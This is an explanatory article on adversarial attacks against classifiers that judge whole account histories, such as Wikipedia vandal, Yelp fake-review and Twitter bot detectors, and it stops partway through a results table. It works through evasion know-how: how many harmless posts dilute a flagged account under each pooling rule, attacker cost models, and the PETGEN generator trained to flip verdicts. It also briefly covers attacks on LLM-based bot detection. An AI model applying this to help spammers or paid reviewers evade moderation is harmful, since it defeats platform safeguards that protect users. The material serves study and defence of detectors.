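# Adversarial attacks on classifiers that judge whole account histories

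## What an account-level classifier reads and how it decides

An account-level classifier is a machine-learning model that reads an online account's history and assigns one label to the whole account, such as bot or human, or vandal or honest editor. The history consists of the account's posts in time order and any metadata the model reads with them. An adversarial attack on such a classifier is a deliberate change to the history, or to what surrounds it, that makes the model assign the wrong label.

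A new Wikipedia editor who changes an article, moves to an unrelated one a few minutes later and does not visit a discussion page may be a vandal, but plenty of honest editors do any one of these things. *VEWS* (Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian, 2015) compared 17,027 editors whom administrators had blocked for vandalism with 16,549 others. Vandals made 35% of their edits within 15 minutes of the previous one and benign editors about 30%, a difference far too small to identify a vandal. The page of the first edit was more informative. About 65% of benign editors began on a discussion page or similar "meta-page", against 10% of vandals. This feature alone classified 77.4% of the editors correctly, and using the whole record raised the figure to 87.8%, with most of the gain coming in the first ten edits. The model did not use the text of the edits. The paper also tested a rule that labelled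 an editor a vandal as soon as ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's automatic tool for scoring single edits, had reverted one of their edits. That rule was right 71.4% of the time.

Other platforms face a similar problem. *TIES* (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2020) describes a Facebook model for detecting fake accounts and advertisers who fail to pay. Yelp filters suspicious reviews, and researchers use the filter's output to train classifiers of fraudulent reviewers. On Twitter, now X, classifiers usually target automated accounts that spread spam or propaganda.

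### From posts to a verdict

Most classifiers that read posts follow the same route. An encoder turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Pooling then combines the post vectors into one vector for the account, and a final layer converts the account vector into a score. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. In symbols, for posts p₁ to p_T:

- hₜ = encode(pₜ), for each post
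- z = pool(h₁, …, h_T), for the account
- s = softmax(Wz), the score for each class
- verdict "malicious" if the malicious score is at or above the threshold

*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025), a design meant to withstand attacks, uses this same final layer. W is a table of learned weights that produces one number per class, and softmax converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the layer gives 1.2 for "malicious" and 0.4 for "benign", the probability of "malicious" is about 0.69. The classifier would flag the account at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

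Pooling can be as simple as taking the mean, the maximum or the sum. If the vectors of three posts have the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 in the same entry, the mean is 0.47, the maximum is 0.9 and the sum is 1.4. Depending on the method, one suspicious post can dominate the account vector or barely affect it, which matters a good deal once an attacker can add posts.

A tester also needs to know how much of the history reaches the encoder. In both *ROBAD* and an earlier attack study, *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021), the classifiers read an account's latest 20 posts and up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, for a maximum of 600 tokens. Older posts don't affect the verdict.

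### How the main designs differ

The hierarchical recurrent neural network (HRNN) uses only text. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running summary after each item. HRNN first reads the words of each post to produce a vector for that post, then reads the post vectors in time order to pool them into one vector for the account. Because the summary changes step by step, the same posts in a different order can produce a different verdict.

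TIES, short for Temporal Interaction Embeddings, reads a sequence of actions rather than the prose that HRNN reads. Each item in the sequence records a source, a target and an action, such as one account sending a friend request to another. To detect fake accounts, Noorshams and colleagues used 44 kinds of action, including liking a post, following a page and messaging a user. The model joins a learned vector for the action to vectors for the source and target, and can add details such as the time since the previous action. The source and target vectors come from a separate system trained on Facebook's graph of friendships, group memberships and similar ties. That system learns to score real connections higher than made-up ones, and accounts with similar connections tend to get similar vectors. A sequence encoder then processes the interactions, an attention layer weights them by learned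 importance, and the model pools them by taking their mean, maximum or sum.

Noorshams and colleagues tested three sequence encoders on 2.5 million accounts, a fifth of them fake. One was recurrent, one was convolutional (it looks at short runs of neighbouring items), and one, DeepSet, ignores order. They compared the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and covers all thresholds at once. None of the three matched an existing Facebook classifier with more than a thousand hand-built features. The recurrent encoder fell short by 0.052 and DeepSet by 0.086, so order evidently carries information. Combining the recurrent encoder's score with the existing classifier's improved on the existing classifier alone by 0.011, a small gain but a worthwhile one at Facebook's scale.

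In the attack literature, "TIES" refers only to the part of Facebook's model that processes sequences. The Yelp and Wikipedia datasets contain no graph, so He et al. kept only that part and fed it posts. An attack that succeeds against this reduced model is weak evidence about Facebook's own system, which also uses graph vectors and a thousand other features.

In feature-based models, an engineer chooses what to measure, and a standard classifier learns which combinations of measurements point to abuse, without using learned post vectors. VEWS, for example, checks for 11 patterns, such as two edits to the same page within three minutes. It also sorts each pair of consecutive edits into one of 60 types and records how often one type follows another. A neural network compresses the resulting table of 3,600 probabilities before the classifier uses it.

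Bot detectors typically use features from the profile, such as follower count, whether the account is verified, and quantities derived from these. In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) ran eight detectors on the same Twitter accounts. The most accurate, at 81.9%, was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that read only profile metadata. A recurrent network that read text and metadata reached 81.7%, and one that read only text reached 71.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that a robust detector should use as many kinds of information as possible. The gap between the two recurrent networks supports this conclusion, but the random forest's top score with metadata alone fits it less well.

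Their results also show that a detector can be much less accurate on newer data. Botometer, a public tool that uses over a thousand features, was right on 96.0% of accounts in a 2017 dataset and on 55.8% in TwiBot-20. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop to bots that had evolved to evade detection. The greater variety of accounts in the newer dataset may also explain some of it.

A large language model can take in an account's whole history in one prompt. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) gave the model an account's profile metadata and all its collected tweets, with the instruction before this material and a reminder of the task after it. The model answered "bot" or "human" and explained its choice, without any training on labelled accounts. This design has no separate encoding and pooling steps, and because the output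 is a word, the operator has no score to inspect or threshold to adjust.

Orenstein and Birman tested three small open-weight models on 2,000 TwiBot-20 accounts, half of them bots. Llama-3-8B caught 99.3% of the bots but also flagged 17.7% of the humans. Gemma-7B caught 86.5% and flagged 8%. Mistral-7B called nearly every account human and caught 4.5% of the bots. When the researchers repeated the test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 84.9% and Gemma's from 89.3% to 79.5%. They suggest that updates to the models may be the cause. That is a little puzzling, since the models ran on a local machine with the randomness setting at zero, unless the researchers downloaded new versions between tests. Anyone measuring an attack on such a model should rerun the unattacked baseline at the same time.

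Graph models add the connections between accounts to any of these inputs. A graph neural network computes an account's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours, such as the accounts it follows or that follow it, so the verdict also depends on other people's accounts. According to *TwiBot-22* (2022), a benchmark that re-ran 35 detectors on nine datasets, leading methods generally use the graph and show promising results on new kinds of bot. Using connections does not guarantee accuracy, though. The graph network in Feng and colleagues' comparison reached only 68.1%, well below the random forest that ignored the graph.

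### The datasets and where their labels come from

Three datasets recur in the research on attacks. The figures below for Yelp and Wikipedia describe the samples that He and colleagues used in their 2021 study and that *ROBAD* reuses.

| Dataset | Accounts | Malicious accounts | Length of history | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviewers | 3,940 | 1,924 | median 9 reviews | Yelp's own review filter |
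| Wikipedia editors | 794 | 397 | median 15 edits | blocks by administrators |
| TwiBot-20 | 229,573, only some with labels | 1,000 of the 2,000 in Orenstein and Birman's sample | latest 200 tweets at most | crowd workers, with further checks |

The Yelp labels need the most caution. According to Stony Brook University's *Dataset Information*, which describes a Yelp collection of this kind, a reviewer counts as a spammer if Yelp's filter has caught any of their reviews, and as benign if it has caught none. An honest customer with one wrongly filtered review is therefore labeled a spammer, while a paid reviewer who has slipped past the filter is labeled benign. The page calls these labels "near" ground truth. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues point out in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* that Yelp keeps its algorithm secret. A classifier trained on these labels learns to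 imitate Yelp's filter, and its test score measures how often it agrees with that filter.

On Wikipedia, the malicious label reflects a human decision. The benign editors are a random sample of editors whom administrators had not blocked for vandalism, so they could include undetected vandals. He and colleagues also removed accounts with fewer than five posts, which probably excludes many of the vandals whom administrators stop after an edit or two.

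For TwiBot-20, Feng and colleagues asked five crowd workers to judge each account against a list of signs such as repeated tweets, irrelevant links and highly automated activity. They accepted a label when four of the five agreed, and they counted Twitter-verified accounts as human without a vote. In unclear cases, the researchers sent the account a question by direct message or examined it themselves, and they discarded accounts they could not agree on. A bot that shows none of the listed signs could easily be labeled human.

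TwiBot-22, the successor to TwiBot-20, has a million users and relies more on machines for its labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) reports that these labels combine eight hand-crafted labels with seven feature-based classifiers, and that they were 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20's. Even so, a detector that resembles those seven classifiers may have an advantage when tested on TwiBot-22.

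### Measuring the classifier

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. He and colleagues report a precision of 0.689 for the reduced TIES on the Wikipedia editors, so about 69 of every 100 editors it flags are vandals. Recall is the share of malicious accounts that the classifier flags. The reduced TIES has a recall of 0.645, so it finds roughly 65 of every 100 vandals. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.666 here.

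HRNN's F1 score of 0.658 on the Wikipedia dataset is poor. Half of the accounts are vandals, so flagging every editor would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667, slightly above HRNN's. On Yelp, flagging everyone would score 0.656, compared with 0.675 for HRNN and 0.683 for TIES. The models targeted in the attack studies are therefore weak even without an attack. TIES's precision and recall imply that it classified about 68% of the Wikipedia editors correctly. VEWS, which uses timing and page types, classified 87.8% correctly on a much larger sample.

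Precision also depends on how common malicious accounts are. They make up almost half of the Yelp sample but 23.9% of the reviewers in the larger Stony Brook collection. TIES has a precision of 0.680 on the Yelp sample. If it made errors at the same rates in the Stony Brook collection, its precision would drop to about 0.41, and most of the reviewers it flagged would be innocent by Yelp's labels.

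A false positive is an innocent account judged malicious. Llama made this error on 177 of the 1,000 humans it classified. Kumar and colleagues instead treat "benign" as the positive class, so their false positive rate of 0.08 is the share of vandals that VEWS missed, and their false negative rate of 0.13 is the share of benign editors it wrongly flagged.

### Measuring the attack

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the classifier's parameters, so they can calculate in advance that a certain wording would lower an account's malicious score from 0.62 to 0.48, and post only that wording. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden, and the attacker may see only the classifier's verdicts on, say, 500 accounts.

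An attacker who can't see a classifier's internals can train a surrogate, a copy that reproduces the classifier's verdicts. If the copy agrees with the original on 450 of 500 accounts, an attack that works on the copy has a fair chance of working on the original. In their simulated black-box attacks, He and colleagues used an HRNN as the surrogate. Orenstein and Birman also assume an attacker without access to the model's internals, like an outsider using a commercial language model that exposes only its inputs and outputs.

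The attack rate is the share of a classifier's initially correct verdicts that the attack reverses. If a classifier judges 600 of 800 accounts correctly and an attack reverses 150 of those verdicts, the attack rate is 25%. He et al. count reversals in both directions, so an attack also succeeds when it makes the classifier label a benign account malicious. Orenstein and Birman count an attack as successful only when a bot that the detector had caught passes as human, which is closer to what most attackers want.

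## How attacking a history differs from attacking a single text

Someone who wants to get a false story past a misinformation filter has to change its wording. They can swap words for synonyms or delete a few, but the story must still make the same claim, or there is no point in posting it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines a successful attack as one that fools the model and meets constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and suspicion. According to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), overlap means similarity between the characters of the two texts. A word from Shakespeare's English in a modern academic paper would fail the suspicion test.

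Attacks of this kind work very well by the usual measures. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report a success rate of over 99% using word substitutions and deletions that kept the texts close to the originals in wording and meaning. Their targets included a model already trained on attacked examples with the correct labels (adversarial training). However, in the surveys in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, human readers often found that two earlier synonym attacks had changed a text's meaning or made it look suspicious.

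An attack on a history can succeed without changing the incriminating text. Suppose a restaurant owner pays a reviewer for ten five-star reviews. The reviewer can keep all ten online, where they continue to attract customers, and add a few ordinary reviews of other places. The attack succeeds if the account-level classifier then labels the account benign. A close precedent is the "good word" attack on email spam filters, which Lowd and Meek described in 2005 and *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) revisits. The spammer leaves the advertisement as it is and appends common words from normal email until the filter lets the message through.

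Research on malware gives a useful way to compare the two problems. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) assesses realistic attacks by which changes the attacker can make, what must still work afterwards, whether the result looks genuine to a person, and whether it survives any clean-up before the model reads it. Just as a malicious app must still run its malicious code, a malicious account must still do its job, which for the paid reviewer means keeping the ten reviews visible. Clean-up matters for accounts too, because if a platform removes duplicate posts before classification, an attacker who appends the same short compliment 20 times has in effect added one post.

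### The label belongs to the account

In *PETGEN*, He and colleagues state the attacker's goal as a formula. Let P be the account's history, y its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) and F the classifier. The attacker looks for a new post p such that

F([P, p]) = 1 − y

where [P, p] is the old history with the new post at the end. In *ROBAD*, He and colleagues turn this around and require a robust classifier to satisfy F([P, p]) = y. Both formulas fix the label before the new post arrives.

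If an attacker replaces every insult in a comment with a compliment, the comment becomes friendly and "benign" is the right verdict. If the paid reviewer adds a sincere review of a bakery, however, the account still contains ten paid reviews. A classifier of single texts would be right to pass the harmless new post, but the post can still be adversarial because of its effect on the verdict about the account.

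*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on models that read a bank client's purchases in time order. In two of its four datasets, the label was the client's age group. An extra drugstore purchase doesn't change a client's age, so if adding one makes the model predict a younger group, the model is wrong. In the other two datasets, the labels were whether the client would leave the bank and whether they would default on a loan. A changed prediction is less clearly an error there, since a client who starts spending again may really be less likely to leave.

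Defences for single texts do not transfer directly to account histories. He and colleagues point out that these defences usually train a model on texts with replaced characters or words, or with noise in the word vectors. An attacker who designs the next item in a sequence leaves the existing items unchanged. A classifier that handles misspellings well may not have been trained on well-written, harmless posts added to change how it classifies the whole history.

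### What an added post has to look like

An attacker often cannot change an account's past activity. Twitter users could not edit their tweets in 2021, when He and colleagues wrote *PETGEN*, and a bank customer cannot add a purchase to last month's statement. A Wikipedia editor can undo an earlier edit, but the page's history then shows both the edit and the undo.

An added post has no original to compare it with, so the overlap constraint does not apply. Instead, the post is compared with the rest of the account. A platform may run a separate detector for posts that differ sharply from a user's earlier ones, and a human moderator can easily spot an off-topic reply. He et al. therefore train their text generator to match the user's writing style, the topic of the page or product, and the user's latest posts.

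An attacker altering a history has more freedom than someone inserting words into a sentence, because two neighbouring posts can be about different things without seeming odd. Fursov and colleagues note the same about neighbouring purchases, but their results show that this freedom has limits. They trained a separate detector to distinguish attacked histories from genuine ones. For two attacks that appended purchases, it was right at least 96.7% of the time on all four datasets. For an attack that replaced purchases inside the history and chose the replacements using a model of normal spending, the detector's accuracy was between 42% and 66%, on data where guessing would score 50%. One of the appending attacks matched clients' histories poorly. On one dataset, only 11% of the purchase types it added had already occurred in the client's history. The detector had also trained on attacked histories,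 an advantage a platform may lack when an attack is new.

Adding even a convincing post changes more than the account's text. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes that come with any real modification "side-effect features." For example, eleven new posts in one afternoon also raise the account's posting rate and shorten the gaps between posts. These changes don't affect a text-only model such as HRNN, but they could affect the output of a model such as VEWS, which checks for edits in quick succession. The attacker can avoid this by spacing out the posts, but the attack then takes longer.

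### The price of a failed attempt

Attackers who cannot see inside a classifier often proceed by trial and error. Against a test copy of a single-text classifier this costs little, and they can try thousands of variants. On a live platform, each attempt that the classifier flags may bring a penalty. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's total cost as

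cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of attempts, Q_flagged is the number the classifier flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any attempt, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, was that a flagged attempt cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. At the time, Meta stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

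In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, an ordinary attack needed 225 attempts, of which the detector flagged 172. A version designed to avoid flags needed 311 attempts, but the detector flagged only 79. If an attacker could use each account for seven flagged attempts, the first attack would take 25 accounts and the second 12.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give a similar estimate for X. A detector flags about half the attempts in a typical attack, so with a limit of ten violations the account would last about 20 posts. They argue that unflagged attempts also constrain an attacker. Some attacks designed to avoid flags make about a million unflagged attempts for every 100 flagged ones. X allows 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 accounts to make a million attempts.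 *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged attempts are enough to alert defenders.

These estimates all come from attacks on image classifiers. Trial and error on a history is probably harder. An attacker whose image is rejected can submit a slightly different one, and the filter scores it afresh. But a post that fails to change the verdict on an account stays in the history and affects the next attempt, unless the platform lets the attacker delete it. The penalty also falls on the account the attacker wanted to protect, perhaps one with years of posts and thousands of followers. Experimenting on a throwaway account risks less, but that account has a different history, so a post that works there may fail on the valuable account.

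An attacker can develop an attack on a surrogate classifier without producing flagged attempts on the real platform, although Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often. Fursov and colleagues also use surrogates in their black-box tests.

### When the user has really changed

The formulas F([P, p]) = 1 − y and F([P, p]) = y assume that the true label stays the same. This is nearly always reasonable for one added post, but much less so for two years of posts. A vandal may lose interest in vandalism and become a useful editor. A criminal may also buy or hijack an honest account, and the new posts should then change the verdict quickly.

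*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives some evidence on how often people change. It follows 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block, for offences such as personal attacks or edit warring. Of these editors, 47.7% were never blocked again. Another 38.5% broke the rules again within six months, although the paper's introduction gives 18% for what seems to be the same figure. Among those who offended again, the median time to the next offence was 32 days, so a clean month is weak evidence of reform.

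The 47.7% probably overstates how many reformed, because about 30% of all editors stopped commenting within six months and some of them had left. The study also excluded accounts that administrators had first blocked for vandalism or spam, on the grounds that people create such accounts in bad faith and have no reason to reform. The study therefore supports leniency towards established members who get into trouble, but it gives little guidance on vandals or paid reviewers.

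Whether added posts should be able to change the verdict depends on what the label means. If "malicious" means that the account has broken the rules, no later post can undo that. If it means that the account is likely to break them now, a long clean record should lower the score. The labels in the Wikipedia dataset record past blocks, so they have the first meaning, but an operator deciding whether to restrict an account today usually needs the second.

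Under the second meaning, a reformed user and a patient attacker may write the same harmless posts, so the text alone can't tell them apart. The time and effort behind the posts are more useful evidence. Writing eleven friendly posts in an afternoon takes almost no effort, while six months of ordinary participation takes a lot and gives the platform six months without abuse. A reformed reviewer might also take down the paid reviews, whereas the attacker needs them to stay up. As a working rule, a tester can count a reversal as an attack when the added posts are few, arrive close together and leave the old abuse in place. A human reviewer should judge accounts with long clean records.

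### How pooling sets the number of posts

The number of harmless posts an attacker needs depends largely on how the classifier pools posts. In this invented example, the classifier pools the posts' scores instead of their vectors, for simplicity. An account has 20 posts, each with a malicious score of 0.7, and the classifier flags the account if the pooled score is at least 0.5. The owner then adds harmless posts that score 0.1 each.

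With mean pooling, write n for the number of old posts, m for their mean score, t for the threshold, b for the score of each new post and k for the number of new posts. The account escapes when the new mean is below the threshold:

- (nm + kb) / (n + k) < t
- nm + kb < nt + kt
- n(m − t) < k(t − b)
- k > n(m − t) / (t − b), as long as b is less than t

Here k must be greater than 20 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 10. Ten posts would bring the mean to exactly 0.5, and the classifier would still flag the account. Eleven would bring it down to 0.487. If the attacker could only write posts that score 0.3, they would need 21.

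The eleven harmless posts still count toward the mean when the owner publishes again. The owner can add another post that scores 0.7 and the mean stays just below the threshold, at 0.494, but a second would bring it back to 0.5. To keep publishing malicious posts indefinitely, the owner needs slightly more than one harmless post for every two malicious ones.

The same formula works for a classifier that averages the post vectors and then applies a linear layer, because applying the layer to the average gives the same result as averaging the layer's outputs for each post. For this classifier, m, b and t must refer to the difference between the "malicious" and "benign" logits (the values before softmax).

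Some classifiers give recent posts more weight. Fursov and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks do this, which would help explain why a couple of added purchases were often enough in their tests. A simple version of the rule is

new score = 0.3 × score of the latest post + 0.7 × old score

After one harmless post, the account's score falls from 0.7 to 0.52, and after a second it falls to 0.394. Two posts are enough whether the account has 20 old posts or 20,000. Even an account with a score of 0.99 would need only three. In return, the classifier reacts quickly when someone hijacks an honest account.

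Maximum pooling removes this attack, because if the account's score is the highest score of any post, adding posts can never lower it. Spam filtering has used a similar idea. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that multiple-instance learners, which treat a message as a collection of parts, withstand good-word attacks better than standard filters that judge the message as a whole.

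Flagging an account whenever any one of its posts scores above a threshold produces more false positives as the history grows. Suppose each post by an honest user has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n posts, or about 18% for 20 posts and 87% for 200. To keep it at 1% for an account with 200 posts, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one post in 20,000. The operator would have to raise the threshold, which would let more malicious posts pass. The attacker can also disguise each malicious post by changing its words, as in an attack on a single text.

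Maximum pooling also protects less when the classifier pools vectors, because the final layer may give some entries a negative weight in the malicious score. If an entry has a weight of −2, a new post that raises that entry from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the malicious score before softmax by 1.2. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* avoids this by ruling out negative weights, and reports that doing so eliminates good-word attacks on spam filters.

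A classifier that reads only a window of recent posts has another weakness. If the window holds 20 posts, as in the classifiers of He and colleagues, each new post pushes out the oldest once the window is full. Seven harmless posts are then enough under mean pooling, instead of eleven, and 20 remove all the evidence under maximum pooling. The table also covers a longer history and the opposite case, in which an account with 20 harmless posts scoring 0.1 starts publishing posts scoring 0.7.

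| Pooling rule | Harmless posts needed to clear 20 malicious ones | Harmless posts needed to clear 200 malicious ones | Malicious posts before the classifier flags an account with 20 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all posts | 11 | 101 | 40 |
| Recency weighting | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum of all posts | no number is enough | no number is enough | 1 |
| Mean of the latest 20 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
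| Maximum of the latest 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Each rule avoids one weakness but has another. Averaging all posts makes a long record of abuse hard to hide, but it lets an account with a long clean record publish a great deal of abuse before the score reaches the threshold. With recency weighting, the score rises faster after abuse and falls faster after clean posts. With the maximum, the score never falls below that of the account's worst post, which is unfair to a reformed user and to anyone whose post the classifier misjudged. More robust pooling rules can reduce these trade-offs, but a tester should first find out which rule the classifier uses and work out a table like this one for it.

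### What an attacker can change

An attacker can change other inputs besides new posts, and controls some inputs more fully than others. The table shows the usual situation, but platforms differ, and the last column in particular needs checking for each one.

| Attack surface | Who controls it | Cost to the attacker | Does the platform keep a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New posts | The account's owner | Low: writing time and posting limits | Yes, with the time of each post |
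| Timing and order | The owner, for future posts only | Waiting | Yes |
| Wording of old posts | The owner, where the platform allows editing | Little effort, but the post may lose its intended effect | Wikipedia keeps every version; others may keep only the latest |
| Presence of old posts | The owner, where the platform allows deletion | The post stops reaching readers | Varies; outsiders often lose access to the text |
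| Profile text and picture | The owner | Almost nothing | Sometimes only the current version |
| Accounts it follows | The owner | Almost nothing | Usually the current list; past changes vary |
| Followers | Other users, including any accounts the attacker runs or pays | Money, or the work of running more accounts | Usually the current list; past changes vary |
| Page, product or thread it responds to | The owner chooses it; other people write most of it | Low, unless the attacker needs one particular target | Yes, but the surrounding text may change later |
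| Replies from others | Other users, including any accounts the attacker runs or pays | Low for provoking replies, higher for staging them | Yes, under the accounts that wrote them |
| The account itself | The owner, who can abandon it and open another | Loss of followers, age and reputation | Yes for each account, but perhaps not for the link between them |

The parts of an account that are easy to change and leave no record deserve attention first. If a platform overwrites the old profile each time the owner edits it, an analyst who later investigates a changed verdict can't tell whether a profile edit caused it. Wikipedia, by contrast, keeps a public log of every block and every later change to a block, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil could reconstruct thousands of editors' histories from it years afterwards. If a blocked editor appeals or a moderator lifts the block early, the original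 entry remains in the log.

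## Attacks that add new posts to the history

An account's owner can nearly always publish something new, so attacks that add posts are the first to test. In the simplest one, the owner republishes one of their old posts on a similar subject. When He and colleagues tried this on the Yelp reviewers, the reduced TIES classifier reversed 11.5% of its originally correct verdicts. They call this attack Copycat and use it as a baseline for PETGEN (short for Personalized Text Generation), which writes a new post for each account. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study of this kind of attack.

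### How PETGEN writes a post

The attacker wants a post p for which F([P, p]) = 1 − y. PETGEN trains a text generator, G, to produce it:

p = G(P, C, b)

P is the user's past posts, C is the context of each of those posts, and b is the context the new post must respond to. On Wikipedia, the context of an edit is the opening paragraph of the page. On Yelp, the context of a review is the text of benign users' reviews of the same restaurant.

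The generator turns each past post into a vector, eₜ, and then decides how much weight to give it. If the new post is about a sushi restaurant, the user's old reviews of sushi restaurants are a better guide than their reviews of burger bars. PETGEN compares the contexts with a topic model, which describes a text by the topics it contains. This gives each past post a similarity score, aₜ, between 0 and 1. The summary of the history is a weighted average:

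- wₜ = exp(aₜ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_T))
- s = w₁e₁ + … + w_T e_T

Three posts with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 51%, 26% and 23%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no post can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another. In a history of 20 posts, one perfect match among 19 unrelated posts gets a weight of 12.5%, compared with 5% under equal weighting. The summary is therefore still mostly an average of the whole history.

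The generator writes one word at a time, combining s with the vector of the previous word at every step. It first learns to predict users' real last posts from their earlier ones. It then trains on four further tasks in turn, repeating the cycle until the results settle.

The style task uses a second network, which compares a generated post with a real one by the same user and learns to tell which is which. The generator learns to produce posts that this network finds harder to distinguish from the user's real ones.

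The attack task uses the classifier's own output. In the formula below, F stands for the classifier's probability that the account is malicious, and the loss for one account is

L = −[(1 − y) log F([P, p]) + y log(1 − F([P, p]))]

For a malicious account, y is 1 and the loss reduces to −log(1 − F). If the classifier gives the account a 0.8 probability of being malicious after the new post, the loss is 1.61. If the probability drops to 0.3, the loss is 0.36. Training reduces this loss, so the generator learns to write posts that make malicious accounts look benign. For a benign account the loss is −log F, and the generator learns to write posts that make the account look malicious. The classifier stays fixed during training, and in a black-box attack a surrogate takes its place.

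The other two tasks keep the post relevant to the target context and to the user's latest three posts. Both use maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two collections of texts. For the target context, the loss is

L = ‖ average of φ(b) over all users − average of φ(p) over all users ‖

where φ converts a text into a list of features. The formula takes the averages before it compares them, so swapping two users' generated posts would leave the loss unchanged. The task can teach the generator to cover the right mix of topics across all users, but it can't ensure that each user gets a post on the right topic. Any match for an individual user has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the weights in s.

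### What one added post achieved

He and colleagues attacked HRNN and the reduced TIES, with the limits described earlier (20 posts, 30 tokens each). They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the accounts into five groups, testing on each group after training on the other four, and averaging the results. Each generated post responded to the same page or restaurant as the user's real next post. The table gives the F1 score after each attack, with the attack rate in brackets.

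| Classifier and dataset | F1 before | Copied old post | PETGEN, white-box | PETGEN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia | 0.601 | 0.550 (21.3%) | 0.474 (27.0%) | 0.511 (24.0%) |
| HRNN, Yelp | 0.636 | 0.610 (8.0%) | 0.550 (21.2%) | 0.530 (22.3%) |
| TIES, Wikipedia | 0.617 | 0.513 (16.3%) | 0.478 (24.0%) | 0.578 (33.0%) |
| TIES, Yelp | 0.686 | 0.625 (11.5%) | 0.501 (35.8%) | 0.554 (19.7%) |

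The copied posts in the table come from the white-box tests. PETGEN was most successful in the white-box attack on TIES with the Yelp reviewers, where one post reversed more than a third of the correct verdicts. PETGEN reversed about a fifth without access to the classifier's parameters.

Three of the competing attacks, HotFlip, TextBugger and UniTrigger, were designed for single texts. They changed or added words in the copied post to mislead the classifier. Against TIES on Yelp, their attack rates were between 9.1% and 11.0%, slightly lower than the rate for the unaltered copy. Malcom, an earlier system that writes whole new comments to fool fake news detectors, did much better, at 21.8%.

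HRNN's F1 on Yelp fell further in the black-box attack than in the white-box attack, although He and colleagues write that F1 always fell less in the black-box attacks. Against TIES on Wikipedia, the black-box attack reversed more correct verdicts than the white-box attack but lowered F1 much less, which could happen if many of the reversals were on benign accounts.

Chance probably explains part of this. Copycat picks an old post at random from those with a similar context and doesn't use the classifier, so it should perform the same in the white-box and black-box tests. Its results nearly match on Yelp, but on Wikipedia the F1 score of TIES after a copied post is 0.513 in the white-box test and 0.615 in the black-box test. If F1 can move by 0.1 between two runs of the same attack, small differences on the Wikipedia data are very weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another.

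The 35.8% attack rate is also the best of five settings, which varied how many recent posts the generated post had to resemble. Against TIES on Yelp, the attack rate was 23.6% with one recent post, 35.8% with three, and 27.3% with five. He and colleagues used three for all their main results. An attacker who couldn't compare the settings beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

### Whether the posts look real

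He and colleagues scored text quality with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts, in this case the real posts in the test data. In the attacks on HRNN with Wikipedia data, PETGEN's posts scored 0.893 and the copied posts scored 0.378. But the copied posts are real edits by the same users, so a measure of realism should not rank them so far below generated text. PETGEN's high score may only mean that its wording is common. He and colleagues report that PETGEN uses a "less diverse set of words" than the attacks that edit copied posts.

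The generated Yelp reviews matched the sentiment of the real reviews in the same contexts in 70.8% of cases. For a paid reviewer, roughly three in ten posts would therefore have a different sentiment from the one the job required. The reviewer could discard those posts and generate more, but the attack rate might be lower for the posts that remained.

In the human evaluation, two people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs of posts, one by PETGEN and one by Malcom, and chose the more realistic. They rated the posts equally realistic in 40% of their judgements and preferred PETGEN's in 35 of the other 60 (58.33%). A fair coin would land heads at least 35 times in 60 tosses about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that PETGEN's posts are more realistic. The raters did not compare either system's posts with real ones, so the test can't show whether a moderator would notice anything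 odd.

### How much the attack training matters

To see which parts of PETGEN matter, He and colleagues tested the basic text generator without the weighting or the four tasks, and then added the components one at a time. These are the attack rates:

| Version | Wikipedia | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Basic generator | 26.5% | 11.7% |
| Attack task alone, against HRNN | 27.5% | 29.5% |
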